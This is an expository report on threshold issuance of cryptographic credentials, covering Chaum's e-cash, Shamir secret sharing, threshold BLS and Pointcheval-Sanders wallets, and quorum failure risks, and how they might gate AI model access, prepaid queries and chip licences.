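# Threshold issuance of AI compute and model-access credentials: what a quorum of authorities protects against, and what it leaves to the verifier

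## Issuers, verifiers and what AI accounting would count

Threshold issuance is a cryptographic technique that splits the power to create digital credentials among several organisations, so that some minimum number of them must act together to create one. A credential here is a signed digital statement that its holder may use something, such as a paid service or a restricted machine. Cryptographers developed the technique for electronic cash and identity documents, where a single bank or registry holding the only secret key is an obvious target. In principle, it could also control access to AI, for instance by requiring several developers or regulators to approve a customer or a chip together. Whether that would help depends on what a credential does when only one organisation issues it, and on how much the credential leaves to whoever checks it.

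*Verifiable Credentials Overview* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the web standards in this field, distinguishes three roles. An issuer creates the credential, a holder keeps and presents it, and a verifier checks it. In its example, a university issues a degree certificate to a graduate, and a prospective employer checks it before deciding whether to hire them. Where several organisations share the issuing power, each is an authority.

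### Signatures, blind signatures and zero-knowledge proofs

A digital signature is a number attached to a message. Only the owner of a secret key can compute it, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the university signs the words "Pat graduated in 2010", the employer can check the signature without calling the university, and changing the year makes the check fail. For security, Slamanig's *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) requires that even an attacker who can obtain signatures on any messages they choose cannot produce a valid signature on a new message.

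A signer makes a blind signature without seeing the message. The usual comparison is a ballot inside an envelope lined with carbon paper. An official checks the voter's name on the outside and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the ballot. The voter then moves the ballot to a plain envelope. The official knows that this voter got one signed ballot but can't later tell which one it was.

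A zero-knowledge proof shows someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a player has drawn a card face down from an ordinary pack and wants to prove that it is red. She lays out all 26 black cards from the rest of the pack, which shows that the hidden card is red but not whether it is a heart or a diamond. The useful kind for credentials is what NIST, the US standards institute, calls a proof of knowledge, in which someone shows that they know a secret that fits a public fact. The secret can be a valid signature from the issuer. The holder proves that they have the signature without showing it, so the verifier has nothing to match against the issuer's files. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, gives the example of a user who proves to a social-media company that they are at least 16 without revealing anything else on their identity document.

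### Electronic cash with one bank

The cryptographer David Chaum proposed electronic cash built on blind signatures in 1982. The published paper, *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983), did not show that a blind signature could exist. Chaum supplied working functions in *Blind Signature System* (1984) and proved that their blindness did not depend on any computation being hard.

*Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990) gives a short version of the scheme. The bank publishes a large number n, whose prime factors it keeps secret, and a scrambling function f that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. To withdraw a dollar, Alice picks a random number x, which will be the coin's serial number, and a second random number r, the blinding factor. She sends the bank r³·f(x) modulo n (the remainder after division by n). The bank takes a dollar from her account and sends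 back the cube root modulo n, which it can compute because it knows the factors. That cube root equals r times the cube root of f(x), so Alice divides by r to get the bank's signature on f(x), a number the bank has never seen.

For example, if n is 33, f(x) is 5 and r is 2, Alice computes 2³ × 5 = 40 and sends the bank 7, the remainder after dividing by 33. The bank returns 28, because 28³ also leaves a remainder of 7. Alice halves 28 to get 14, and anyone can confirm that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. The bank saw 7 and 28 during the withdrawal, but the coin it later receives carries x and 14. Even with a real modulus of several hundred digits, the bank cannot connect the two, because every pairing of a withdrawal with a coin has a blinding factor that fits it.

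Since the bank cannot read what it signs, it cannot rely on a value written on the coin. In Chaum's *Achieving Electronic Privacy*, a plain-language account from 1992, the signing key determines the coin's value, so every message signed with one key is worth a dollar and every message signed with another is worth five.

Alice spends the coin by giving x and the signature to Bob's shop. Bob checks the signature with the bank's public key and deposits the coin at the bank. The bank checks the signature again, confirms that x is not on its list of spent coins, adds x to the list and credits Bob's account.

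The scheme needs a list of spent coins because a coin is only a pair of numbers, and a copy works as well as the original. Every copy carries the same valid signature, which proves that the bank made the coin but can't show whether someone has already used it. The scheme detects reuse by checking the list for the coin's serial number, which is the same each time the coin comes back.

In online checking, the shop checks the coin with the bank before handing over the goods, which stops the second use. This requires a message to the bank for every sale, which Chaum thought reasonable for large sums but far too expensive for a newspaper. In offline checking, the shop hands over the goods first and reports to the bank later. Chaum and his co-authors made this tolerable with a coin that identifies a person who spends it twice. The coin contains a row of pairs, each of which splits Alice's account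 number into two parts that look random separately but reveal the number when combined. At the till, Bob sends a random string of zeros and ones, and for each pair Alice opens the part that Bob's digit selects. One payment therefore reveals nothing about her. If she spends the coin again at another shop, the two strings almost certainly differ somewhere, which gives the bank both parts of a pair. With 50 pairs, the chance that two random strings match is one in 2⁵⁰. To check that Alice has used her real account number, the bank has her prepare twice as many pairs as it needs, opens a random half of them, and signs the rest.

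This identifies the cheater only after the second shop has handed over its goods. That is good enough for a dollar, which the bank can recover from Alice, but it is less reassuring when the goods are an answer from a dangerous model, which nobody can take back.

### Three things an AI credential could count

A credential of this sort might fit in at least three places in AI services, with the roles divided differently in each. In the table, "entitlement" means whatever justifies issuing the credential.

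| | Prepaid model queries | Access to a restricted model | Chip licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The model provider | The body that vets customers | A regulator |
| Holder | The customer | The vetted customer | The chip |
| Verifier | The provider's server | The developer's server | A processor on the same chip |
| Entitlement | Payment | A passed vetting | Approval of the chip's owner |
| What is counted | Credits | Nothing, or time until expiry | Clock cycles or days |

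Prepaid credits are the closest to cash. A customer buys credits from a model provider and spends them on queries. With blind issuance, the provider could collect its money without building a history of what each customer asks. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2026), a draft specification by Schlesinger and Katz, lists credits for an API (the interface through which software sends queries to a model) among its uses. The provider both issues and accepts the credits, so it can keep the record of spent credits beside the server that answers queries. Credits are a slightly awkward unit because a query's cost can depend on the length of the answer, which isn't known in advance. The draft can handle this because it lets the customer put up a number of credits and the provider return the unused ones.

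The draft also relies on keyed verification, in which the server checks credentials with the same secret key used to issue them. Slamanig notes that this allows more efficient constructions. Chaum's coins use public verification, so a shop can check a coin without being able to make one.

Restricted models separate the issuer from the verifier. In June 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). After the government lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5, Anthropic redeployed the model to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies access to the most advanced models before the public gets them. Neither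 account mentions a cryptographic credential. A list of names may well be enough while one government deals with a handful of companies, but a credential would be more useful if many developers had to honour the same approval.

A vetted customer can use such an approval any number of times, so repeated use is not a sign of fraud, and a record of spent credentials cannot catch an approved company that lends its credential to an unapproved one. Slamanig describes the typical remedy, tying the credential to a piece of hardware, and points out that people can still lend the hardware.

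Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, proposes a chip that halts unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The example licence allows one particular chip 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which is about a week at 1.7 gigahertz. Blind issuance would not suit this design, because the licence has to name the chip. The record of spent licences is a single number in the chip's memory, since the chip accepts only a licence whose number is higher than any it has used before. Clock cycles measure how long a chip runs, not what it computes. Petrie accepts this because the immediate aim is to switch chips on or off, with finer controls left for later. Unusually, the verifier is the chip itself, which sits in a data centre belonging to the company it is supposed to restrain.

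### Corrupted issuers and corrupted verifiers

In all of these cases, two different failures can let someone use a service they aren't entitled to. They are easy to confuse because the result looks the same from outside.

A corrupted issuer creates credentials that nobody has earned. A thief with the provider's signing key can make a million credits without paying for one, and an official can approve a company that was never vetted. Petrie lists a possible attack of this kind on chip licensing, in which anyone who obtains the regulator's private key can write licences that appear authentic. The signatures in these cases are genuine, so an honest verifier working correctly will accept them. Blind issuance makes the damage harder to undo, because the bank cannot tell an unearned coin from one that Alice paid for. At best, it notices that more coins are coming back than it sold. Petrie suggests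 requiring signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of them. Splitting the issuing key addresses the same failure.

A corrupted verifier grants service without a proper check. An intruder might switch off the check on a model server, an employee might make an exception for a friend, or a chip's owner might load firmware that skips the licence check. The person who benefits may hold a forged credential, a spent one or none at all, so it doesn't matter how many authorities must sign a real one. With keyed verification, a server that holds the issuing key to check credentials can also create them, so one break-in compromises both issuance and verification.

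Electronic cash gives the verifier a strong reason to be careful, because a shop that accepts a worthless coin loses the goods and gets nothing from the bank. A developer that lets an unvetted customer use a restricted model loses very little and may gain a sale, while the harm falls on the people the restriction protects. Even with cash, the incentive is incomplete. Chaum, Fiat and Naor describe a customer, Alice, who pays one shopkeeper, Bob, and then tells an accomplice, a second shopkeeper named Charlie, exactly what passed between her and Bob. Both shops send the bank the same record. The bank knows that one of them is lying, but it cannot tell which one and cannot trace the coin to Alice. They propose giving each shop its own fixed string of digits to use when taking payment, so that Charlie cannot pass off Bob's record as his own. This protects the bank from paying twice, but it would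 not stop a shop from giving its goods away and reporting no sale. The AI equivalent, a developer that gives an unvetted customer access and reports nothing, is the case to worry about.

In this report, a verifier is the party or device that checks a credential and then grants the service. The term is used confusingly in this literature because more than one party may do the checking. *Compact and Divisible E-Cash with Threshold Issuance*, by Rial and Piotrowska, replaces the bank with a group of authorities. The shops, called providers, verify each payment when a user makes it. The authorities verify it again when the provider deposits it, and compare it with all earlier deposits to find coins that were spent twice. Both could reasonably be called verifiers, but this report uses the term only for the provider's role. The distinction matters because the authorities check only the payments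 that a provider chooses to deposit.

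## How t of n authorities issue a spendable credential

Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides an issuing key among n authorities so that any t of them can recover it, while fewer than t learn nothing about it. Simply cutting the key into pieces works badly. If three authorities each keep a third of the digits, they need all three pieces to issue anything, and a thief who steals two only has to guess the rest. Threshold issuance combines secret sharing with a kind of signature that the authorities can make piece by piece.

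### Sharing a key among three authorities

Suppose the key is the number 4 and any two of three authorities should be able to use it. All arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. Whoever sets up the system picks a random number, say 3, and forms the line 4 + 3z. The key is the line's value at z = 0. Authority 1 gets the value at z = 1, which is 7. Authority 2 gets the value at z = 2, which is 10. Authority 3 gets the value at z = 3, which is 13, or 2 modulo 11.

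A single share reveals nothing about the key. Authority 1 knows that the line has the value 7 at z = 1, but for each possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one slope gives that value, so every key remains equally likely. Two shares determine the line. To recover the key, the authorities multiply each share by a number called a Lagrange weight, which depends only on which authorities take part, and add the results. For authorities 1 and 3, the weights are 7 and 5, and 7 × 7 + 5 × 2 = 59. Dividing 59 by 11 leaves a remainder of 4, which is the key.

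The weight for authority 1 is (0 − 3)/(1 − 3), or 3/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The weight is therefore 3 × 6 = 18, which leaves 7. If authority 2 takes part instead of authority 3, the weights are 2 for authority 1 and 10 for authority 2. Then 2 × 7 + 10 × 10 = 114, which again leaves 4.

A larger quorum uses a random polynomial of degree t − 1 instead of a line. Any t points determine the polynomial, but t − 1 points are consistent with every possible key.

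### Signing with shares

The authorities could combine their shares to recover the key each time they sign, but the computer that combined them could keep a copy of the key and issue credentials alone from then on. Threshold signatures avoid this by having each authority sign with its own share. The holder then combines the signatures without reassembling the key.

*Blind and Threshold Blind Signatures* (Abraham, Stern and Tomescu, 2026) explains the idea using BLS signatures, which are especially simple. The signer uses a public hash function to turn the message into a group element h, and raises h to the power of the secret key. In the threshold version, each authority raises h to the power of its own share. The holder raises each answer to its Lagrange weight and multiplies the results together. Multiplying powers of h adds their exponents, so the product is h raised to the same weighted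 sum of shares that recovered the key.

The three shares above provide an example. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so their exponents follow the same arithmetic modulo 11 as the shares. If h is 2, a signer with the whole key would compute 2⁴ = 16. Authority 1 computes 2⁷, which is 13 modulo 23, and authority 3 computes 2² = 4. The holder then computes 13⁷ × 4⁵, which is 16 modulo 23, the same signature that the key 4 would have produced, although nobody reconstructed the key. With numbers this small, anyone could find the share 7 by trying out exponents. In the enormous groups that real systems use, no known method can find a share in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

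The holder can blind the message, as with Chaum's coins, by raising h to a random power before sending it and undoing this after combining the answers. (In the article by Abraham and colleagues, t is the degree of the polynomial, so a quorum there has t + 1 members.)

The whole key could still exist in one place at the start, when somebody draws the line. Distributed key generation prevents this. Each authority draws its own random polynomial, sends every other authority one point on it, and adds up the points it receives. The sums are shares of a key that nobody has ever seen. González Luque (2026), in *On the Distributed Issuance of Credentials*, counts distributed key generation as one of three parts of threshold issuance, along with sharing the key and combining partial signatures. It is optional in many designs, including the one below, but an organisation that skips it has to trust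 whoever generates the shares to delete the original key.

### From a request to a wallet

A threshold BLS signature is enough for one coin. The compact scheme by Rial and Piotrowska issues a wallet of L coins with a single signature, and "compact" means that the wallet's size does not grow with L. The scheme builds on a single-bank design that Camenisch, Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya published in 2005. Its threshold issuance comes from Coconut, a credential system that Sonnino, Al-Bassam and colleagues (2018) designed for groups of authorities that do not trust each other.

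The wallet is a signature on two secret numbers. One is the holder's secret key k, which is the same in all of the holder's wallets. The other is a random number v, which the holder picks separately for each wallet and uses to derive all of that wallet's coins.

Key generation comes first. The scheme uses Pointcheval-Sanders signatures, for which the secret key consists of three numbers, x, y₁ and y₂. A signature on k and v is a pair made up of a base h and the value

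h^(x + y₁k + y₂v).

Each of the three numbers gets its own random polynomial of degree t − 1, and authority i receives one point on each. One public key is used to check finished wallets, and each authority has its own public key for checking its part. The holder registers a public key g^k, where g is a fixed element that everyone knows.

To request a wallet, the holder picks v and computes a commitment to k and v, a number that fixes both values without revealing them. The holder hashes the commitment to get the base h, then blinds h^k and h^v by multiplying each by a random factor. The holder attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the commitment and the blinded values contain the same k and v, and that k belongs to the registered public key, then sends the same request to at least t authorities.

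The authorities therefore learn who is asking, and if they compare requests they can tell that these concern the same wallet. They do not learn v, which they would need to recognise the coins later. The proof does not show that the holder has paid or passed any vetting, so each authority has to confirm that separately before it answers.

The scheme follows Coconut in making h a hash of the commitment. In the original Pointcheval-Sanders scheme, the signer chooses h at random. Several authorities would choose different bases, and powers of different bases do not combine. With the hash, every authority computes the same h without communicating with the others. Two wallets also need different bases. If they shared one, a holder could square the first signature, divide it by the second and obtain a valid signature on a third pair of numbers that no authority had approved. Hashing the commitment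 prevents this, since a holder cannot open the same commitment to two different pairs.

An authority that accepts the request computes its answer from its three shares and the blinded values. The holder removes the blinding with the help of that authority's public key to get a partial wallet, h^(xᵢ + y₁ᵢk + y₂ᵢv), where xᵢ, y₁ᵢ and y₂ᵢ are the authority's shares. The holder can check the partial wallet immediately and, if it is invalid, turn to another authority.

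As in the example with 2 and 23, the holder raises each of t partial wallets to its Lagrange weight and multiplies the results. Because k and v are the same in every partial wallet, the weights combine the shares xᵢ into x, y₁ᵢ into y₁ and y₂ᵢ into y₂. The product is the complete signature.

### Spending a coin and catching a second use

A wallet's coins have the numbers 0 to L − 1. To spend coin number l, the holder computes μ = 1/(v + l + 1), where the division is again modular, and sends the provider two values:

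S = δ^μ (the serial number)

T = g^(k + Rμ) (the double-spending tag)

Here δ is another fixed public element. Both sides compute the challenge R by hashing the payment details, which must include the provider's identity and be different for every payment.

Modulo 11, a wallet with v = 2 would have coins with the μ values 4, 3, 9 and so on, which are the inverses of 3, 4, 5 and so on. With a full-size modulus, serial numbers made this way look random, and nobody without v can tell that they come from the same wallet.

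The holder also sends a zero-knowledge proof that S and T come from the k and v in a validly signed wallet, and that l lies between 0 and L − 1. The last condition limits the wallet to L coins. Without it, the holder could keep producing coins with fresh serial numbers after the first L. The holder disguises the signature with new random numbers before every payment, so the provider sees nothing that repeats. The provider checks everything with the public key and learns only how many coins it has received.

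The provider deposits the payment by posting it on a bulletin board that all the authorities read. An authority looks for earlier payments with the same serial number. If it finds one with identical payment details, the provider has deposited the same payment twice. The details name the provider, so nobody else can deposit a copy of the payment record, a problem that concerned Chaum, Fiat and Naor.

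If the serial numbers match but the payment details differ, the authority has two tags with the same k and μ but different challenges:

T₁ = g^(k + R₁μ)

T₂ = g^(k + R₂μ)

The authority raises T₂ to the power R₁ and divides it by T₁ raised to the power R₂. The term R₁R₂μ appears in both exponents and cancels, leaving g^((R₁ − R₂)k). Since the authority knows both challenges, it can take the root of order R₁ − R₂ to get g^k, the public key of the person who spent the coin twice.

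In an example modulo 11, the holder's key is 6, the coin's μ value is 4, and the challenges are 2 and 5. The exponents of the two tags are 6 + 2 × 4 = 14 ≡ 3 and 6 + 5 × 4 = 26 ≡ 4. Combining them gives (2 × 4 − 5 × 3) / (2 − 5) = 7/3. The inverse of 3 is 4, so this equals 7 × 4 = 28 ≡ 6, the holder's key.

This is secret sharing again, with a quorum of two. The exponents 3 and 4 are points on the line 6 + 4R, and the holder's key is the value at R = 0. Each payment reveals one point on the line. One point does not identify anyone, but a second payment with the same coin determines the line. A single tag replaces the long row of number pairs that Chaum's coin needed. The authorities see g³ and g⁴, not the exponents, so they get g⁶, which they can use to look up the offender in the register but not to spend the offender's other coins.

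Rial and Piotrowska made withdrawals faster than in the 2005 scheme by letting the holder choose v alone. However, a dishonest holder can pick v for one wallet and v + 1 for the next, so that coin 1 of the first has the same serial number as coin 0 of the second. The two coins then collide even though nobody has spent either of them twice. If two accomplices with different keys do this, the formula generally gives a number that matches no registered key. The security proof covers such cases by showing that the procedure never blames an honest holder, and that a collision which leads to no registered key did not involve double-spending.

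The tag catches the reuse of a coin, but not a holder who collects two wallets for one entitlement, since both wallets are genuine and their serial numbers differ. In *Attribute-Based Threshold Issuance Anonymous Counting Tokens*, Rabaninejad, Abdolmaleki and colleagues address a similar problem in digital identity, where one person tries to register several times. In their scheme, the authorities jointly sign a hidden attribute that is unique to the applicant, such as a social security number. Once the applicant removes the blinding, the signature contains no randomness, so the same attribute always gives the same token. The authorities keep a list of tokens and turn away any applicant whose token is already on it.

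It is difficult to prove that the token is correct while keeping the attribute secret. If applicants revealed how they had blinded the attribute, a verifier could try every possible social security number until one matched. The applicant therefore splits the blinded attribute into many shares, gets signatures on all of them, and reveals a random selection for checking. To cheat, an applicant would have to guess the selection in advance. For AI access, the attribute could be a company's registration number, although a company with several subsidiaries would have several numbers.

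### What a wallet costs to issue and spend

Rial and Piotrowska tested their scheme with 100 authorities, a quorum of 70 and 100 coins per wallet. They ran each step 300 times on a rented server with a 2.2 GHz processor. Preparing a request took 9.16 milliseconds on average, and each authority needed 8.64 milliseconds to check and answer it. Aggregating 70 partial wallets took 65.28 milliseconds.

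The holder also has to check every answer, which takes 8.47 milliseconds each, or about 0.6 seconds for 70 answers. That is far longer than all the holder's other work takes. In total, the holder's computer spends about two thirds of a second on a wallet of 100 coins, and the time would be the same for a wallet of 10,000. These figures leave out the network. Sonnino and colleagues measured a delay of about 600 milliseconds when a client collected and combined Coconut credentials from 10 authorities around the world. Neither delay would matter much for something a customer does once a day. The e-cash paper was written by two researchers at the privacy company Nym, which has published a version of the compact scheme as a software library.

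The paper includes a second scheme, for divisible e-cash. Its wallets have the same form and the authorities issue them the same way, but one payment can cover any number of coins with the same amount of work.

| | Compact, one coin | Divisible, up to 100 coins |
|---|---|---|
| Holder makes a payment | 34.75 ms | 124.49 ms |
| Provider checks it | 34.15 ms | 129.81 ms |
| Authority identifies a double-spender | 1.61 ms | 133.81 ms with 100 registered users |

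In the compact scheme, every coin needs its own serial number and tag. Spending two coins in one payment took 53.43 milliseconds, so the second coin added about 19 milliseconds. If each further coin adds the same time, the divisible scheme is faster for the holder at about six coins or more. A payment of 1,267 coins, made one coin at a time, would take 44 seconds in the compact scheme.

The usual remedy is to have coins of different values. The authorities run several copies of the compact scheme side by side, one for coins worth 1, another for coins worth 2, and so on up to 1,000. This brings the payment of 1,267 down to about a quarter of a second. Rial and Piotrowska estimate that payments are faster on average than in the divisible scheme for prices between 1 and 100, at 91 milliseconds, but not for prices up to 1,000, at 136 milliseconds. Coins of different values also create a need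 for change, which a provider can't give, so a holder with only two coins worth 10 cannot pay a price of 11.

The divisible scheme shifts work from the holder to the authorities, who must calculate the serial numbers themselves before they can look for repeats. When they find a repeat, they must check the registered public keys one by one, so the search would take 10,000 times as long with a million users as it did in the test with 100 users. The scheme's setup also involves a secret number that somebody has to delete. Anyone who kept it could produce coins with numbers below the permitted range, and so get more than L coins out of a wallet.

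For AI services, the choice between the compact and divisible schemes depends on how much a coin buys. If one coin pays for one query, the compact scheme is faster in every respect, and 35 milliseconds is short compared with the time a large model takes to answer. If a coin is worth a fraction of a cent and a long answer costs thousands of them, the provider would need either coins of several values or the divisible scheme.

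### Newer threshold blind signatures

Since 2025, cryptographers have published several improvements to threshold blind signatures, the tool that would issue coins one at a time. *Stronger Security for Threshold Blind Signatures* (Lehmann, Nazarian and Özbay, 2025) redefined forgery for the case where some authorities are corrupt.

*Round-Optimal Threshold Blind Signatures without Random Oracles* (Fuchsbauer, Regen and Wee, 2026) presents a scheme that needs only one message in each direction and avoids the common but unrealistic assumption that a hash function behaves like a perfectly random one. The scheme is about half as efficient as blind BLS signatures. *Threshold Blind Signatures from CDH* (Reichle and Reinke, 2025) presents a scheme without pairings, the relatively slow operations used to check both BLS and Pointcheval-Sanders signatures.

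*Non-interactive Blind Signatures with Threshold Issuance* (Baldimtsi, Hanzlik and Yadav, 2026) removes the need for the holder to send a request. The authorities prepare partial signatures in advance for a particular holder, who combines them locally. The signed messages can only be random strings, which is enough for a coin because its serial number is random anyway. A group of developers could use this to send each vetted customer a monthly allowance without waiting for the customer to ask.

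A large quantum computer could break most of these schemes by working out the secret exponents. *Lattice-based Threshold Blind Signatures* (Faller, Niot and Reichle, 2026) presents the first threshold blind signature meant to withstand such an attack. Its security rests on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

All of these produce signatures on single messages. A hundred uses would take a hundred signatures, and identifying double-spenders offline would require adding a tag like the one above. With online checking, the tag is less important and single signatures may be enough.

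### One shared key or a key for each authority

Several authorities can also approve a credential without sharing a key. Slamanig distinguishes systems in which each issuer has its own signing key from those in which the issuers hold shares of a single key. The holder's two main options with independent keys are to present a list of ordinary signatures for the verifier to count, or to merge blind signatures from several authorities into a single blind multi-signature.

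| | Shared threshold key | List of ordinary signatures | Blind multi-signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier stores | One public key | Every authority's public key, and t | Every authority's public key, and t |
| Size of the signature | Constant | Grows with t | Constant, plus a list of signers |
| Replacing an authority | Authorities generate new shares | Verifiers update their lists | Verifiers update their lists |
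| Can authorities recognise what they signed? | No, with blind issuance | Yes | No |
| Does the credential show who signed? | No | Yes | Yes |

Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, call the list of signatures the trivial scheme. Each authority makes its own key pair and signs the message, and the verifier accepts if it finds t valid signatures. Bitcoin users protect shared funds this way. The signature's size and the time to check it grow in proportion to t. At 64 bytes per signature, a common size, a quorum of 70 would need 4,480 bytes, while a quorum of three would need only 192, which is negligible for most applications. A list is therefore hard to improve on when the quorum is small and nobody needs blindness, as with a licence that has to name a particular chip.

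*Blind Multisignatures for Anonymous Tokens with Decentralized Issuance* (Karantaidou, Renawi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the independent keys but combines the signatures into one and hides the message from the authorities. The holder requests a blind BLS signature from each authority separately and multiplies together the signatures of those that answer. The verifier combines those authorities' public keys and checks the product with one calculation. The token is 64 bytes long, however many authorities sign it. A second version avoids pairings, but its tokens take 128 bytes, issuing one takes three rounds of messages, and the verifier needs all the public keys separately.

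Simply multiplying signatures and keys would allow a rogue-key attack. An attacker who joins last can look at the honest authorities' public keys and announce a key that cancels them out. The attacker alone then controls the combined key. Karantaidou and colleagues prevent this in the BLS version by raising each key to a power computed by hashing the whole set of keys, so the attacker cannot choose a key that cancels the others without also changing the powers.

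Independent keys make it easier to change the membership. A new authority can generate and publish a key without a ceremony with the others, but the verifiers have to learn about the change. If an authority turns out to be corrupt, its signature still counts at every server or chip that has not yet removed its key. Each verifier also counts the signatures itself, so setting t too low on one server weakens the rule only on that server. A verifier that uses a single threshold key does not have to set t.

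With a shared key, the authorities have to do the work when their membership changes. Sonnino and colleagues note that adding or removing an authority means running key generation again, although methods for renewing shares can reduce this burden. To renew the shares of the line 4 + 3z, the authorities add a random line that passes through zero, such as 5z. The new line is 4 + 8z, with shares 1, 9 and 6. The key is still 4, so the public key stays the same and verifiers need not do anything. Combining an old share with a new one gives the wrong key. For example, authority 1's old share of 7 and authority 3's new share of 6 give 2 instead of 4. The authorities can therefore exclude a member by renewing the shares without it, if the others delete their old shares. If one of them keeps its old share, it and the excluded member can still recover the key.

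Independent keys reduce privacy somewhat, because a blind multi-signature hides which withdrawal a token came from only among tokens with the same set of signers. With 10 authorities and a quorum of 7, there are 120 possible sets, which is probably harmless if there are many thousands of customers. With the 100 authorities and quorum of 70 in the e-cash benchmark, there are about 3 × 10²⁵. If holders chose their authorities at random, nearly every token would have a unique set of signers, and the authorities could link it to its withdrawal. Karantaidou and colleagues point out that the system can fix one set of signers for everybody during a given period. This restores the privacy, but holders can no longer use whichever authorities respond.

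### Finding out who signed a bad credential

The visible list of signers also has the advantage of showing who approved a credential. Suppose that seven of ten developers approve a customer who should have failed the vetting, and the others want to know which seven. With a shared threshold key, they can't find out from the credential, because the finished signature is the same number for every quorum. In the toy example, authorities 1 and 3 produced the signature 16, and authorities 1 and 2 would have produced 16 as well. The authorities' own records might help, but dishonest authorities could leave the approval out.

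Boneh and Komlo call signatures of this sort private, and those that identify their signers accountable. An organisation may want privacy so that outsiders can't learn how many machines an attacker would have to break into. But if three of five bank executives must authorise a transfer and it turns out to be fraudulent, the bank will want to know which three signed. Lists of signatures and blind multi-signatures are accountable. Karantaidou and colleagues suggest that a system could penalise a signer whose name keeps turning up on misused tokens. That record would be imperfect evidence against the signer, because an honest authority can approve a customer who later misbehaves, and a thief who steals an authority's key can sign as that authority.

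Boneh and Komlo propose a compromise in which the signers make an accountable signature, encrypt it, and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted text contains valid signatures from a quorum. Outsiders can check the proof but cannot see who signed. Someone with a separate tracing key can decrypt the names, and several parties can share that key so that none of them can trace signatures alone. A signature that hides a full list of signers needs at least one bit for each of the n authorities, so its size grows with n. In the simpler of the two practical versions, a signature for a group of 20 authorities would take roughly 2 kilobytes. The signers see the message they sign, so the scheme suits approving a named company or chip but not, as it stands, issuing anonymous coins.

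Accountable schemes are also vulnerable to an attacker who steals keys one at a time until they have a quorum. Boneh, Partap and Rotem's *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* gives the first accountable schemes in which the signers can renew their shares without changing the public key or the threshold.

The double-spending tag in anonymous coins can serve some of the same purpose if a designer applies it to the party that hands out the coins. In *Automatic Teller Machines for Offline E-cash* (Chakraborti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a bank makes the coins and a network of machines dispenses them, even while the connection to the bank is down. With each coin, the machine gives the customer a voucher that contains the machine's public key, hidden in a tag. The challenge in this tag depends on the customer, so a hijacked machine that gives the same coin to two customers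 produces two points on one line, from which the bank can calculate which machine it was. Honest machines and customers stay anonymous, and a coin is about 1 kilobyte. However, the machines can only dispense coins that the bank has made. The bank still holds the whole minting key, and a thief who steals it can make new coins that can't be traced to any machine.

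## How independent the authorities are

Splitting an issuing key helps only while an attacker controls fewer than t of the authorities. Each authority therefore has to be hard to break into, and the break-ins have to be independent, meaning that a successful break-in at one authority doesn't make one at another more likely.

Suppose a system has five authorities, any three can issue a credential, and an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each authority in a given year. There are 10 ways to pick three authorities out of five, so if the break-ins are independent, the chance that exactly three succeed is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95². Adding the much smaller chances of four and five brings the total to about 0.12%. With a single issuer the chance would be 5%, so the quorum makes forgery about 43 times less likely.

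A common-cause failure is a single event that compromises all five authorities, such as a flaw in software they all use. Adding a 1% chance of such a failure raises the chance of forgery to about 1.1%, nine tenths of which comes from the common cause. The quorum is now only about five times safer than a single issuer, which the same event could also compromise.

Raising t does little about this. The table's last column assumes that each authority also has a separate 5% chance of being unavailable when a holder needs it.

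| Authorities needed, out of 5 | Forgery, independent break-ins only | Forgery, with a 1% common cause | Issuance blocked by independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 23.4% | 0.00003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 22.6% |

Requiring four authorities instead of three cuts the risk from independent compromises to about 0.003%, but the total risk barely changes because the common cause compromises all five. It also makes issuance easier to block, since an attacker or an accident now has to disable only two authorities (n − t + 1). The chance of that is about 2.3%.

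The web's certificate system resembles the first row. Browsers trust many companies, called certificate authorities, to vouch for the identity of websites, and any one of them can vouch for almost any site. Each additional authority therefore makes forgery more likely, because an attacker needs to compromise only one, however secure the others are. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran.

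Break-ins can be correlated even if the authorities share nothing. If attackers have a 1% chance of breaking into each authority in half of all years, and a powerful new technique raises it to 9% in the other half, the average is still 5%. But the chance that they break into three or more in the same year is 0.32%, nearly three times the figure for independent break-ins. Attackers also choose their targets, and one who has two of the three keys needed will concentrate on getting a third.

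### Several keys in the same hands

Cryptocurrency networks provide the best record of how quorums fail, because many of them use quorums to guard large sums and thefts from them are public. The authorities in these networks are usually called validators.

Sky Mavis, the company behind the game Axie Infinity, ran a network called Ronin, whose users deposited money on the Ethereum blockchain and spent it on Ronin. Releasing a deposit required signatures from five of nine validators. Ronin's *Back to Building* recounts that in March 2022 attackers tricked a Sky Mavis employee and used that employee's access to reach the four validators the company ran itself. The fifth signature belonged to Axie DAO, a separate organisation that had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during a busy period in November 2021. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody revoked the permission, so the attackers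 could produce all five signatures through one company's systems. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user complained of being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether.

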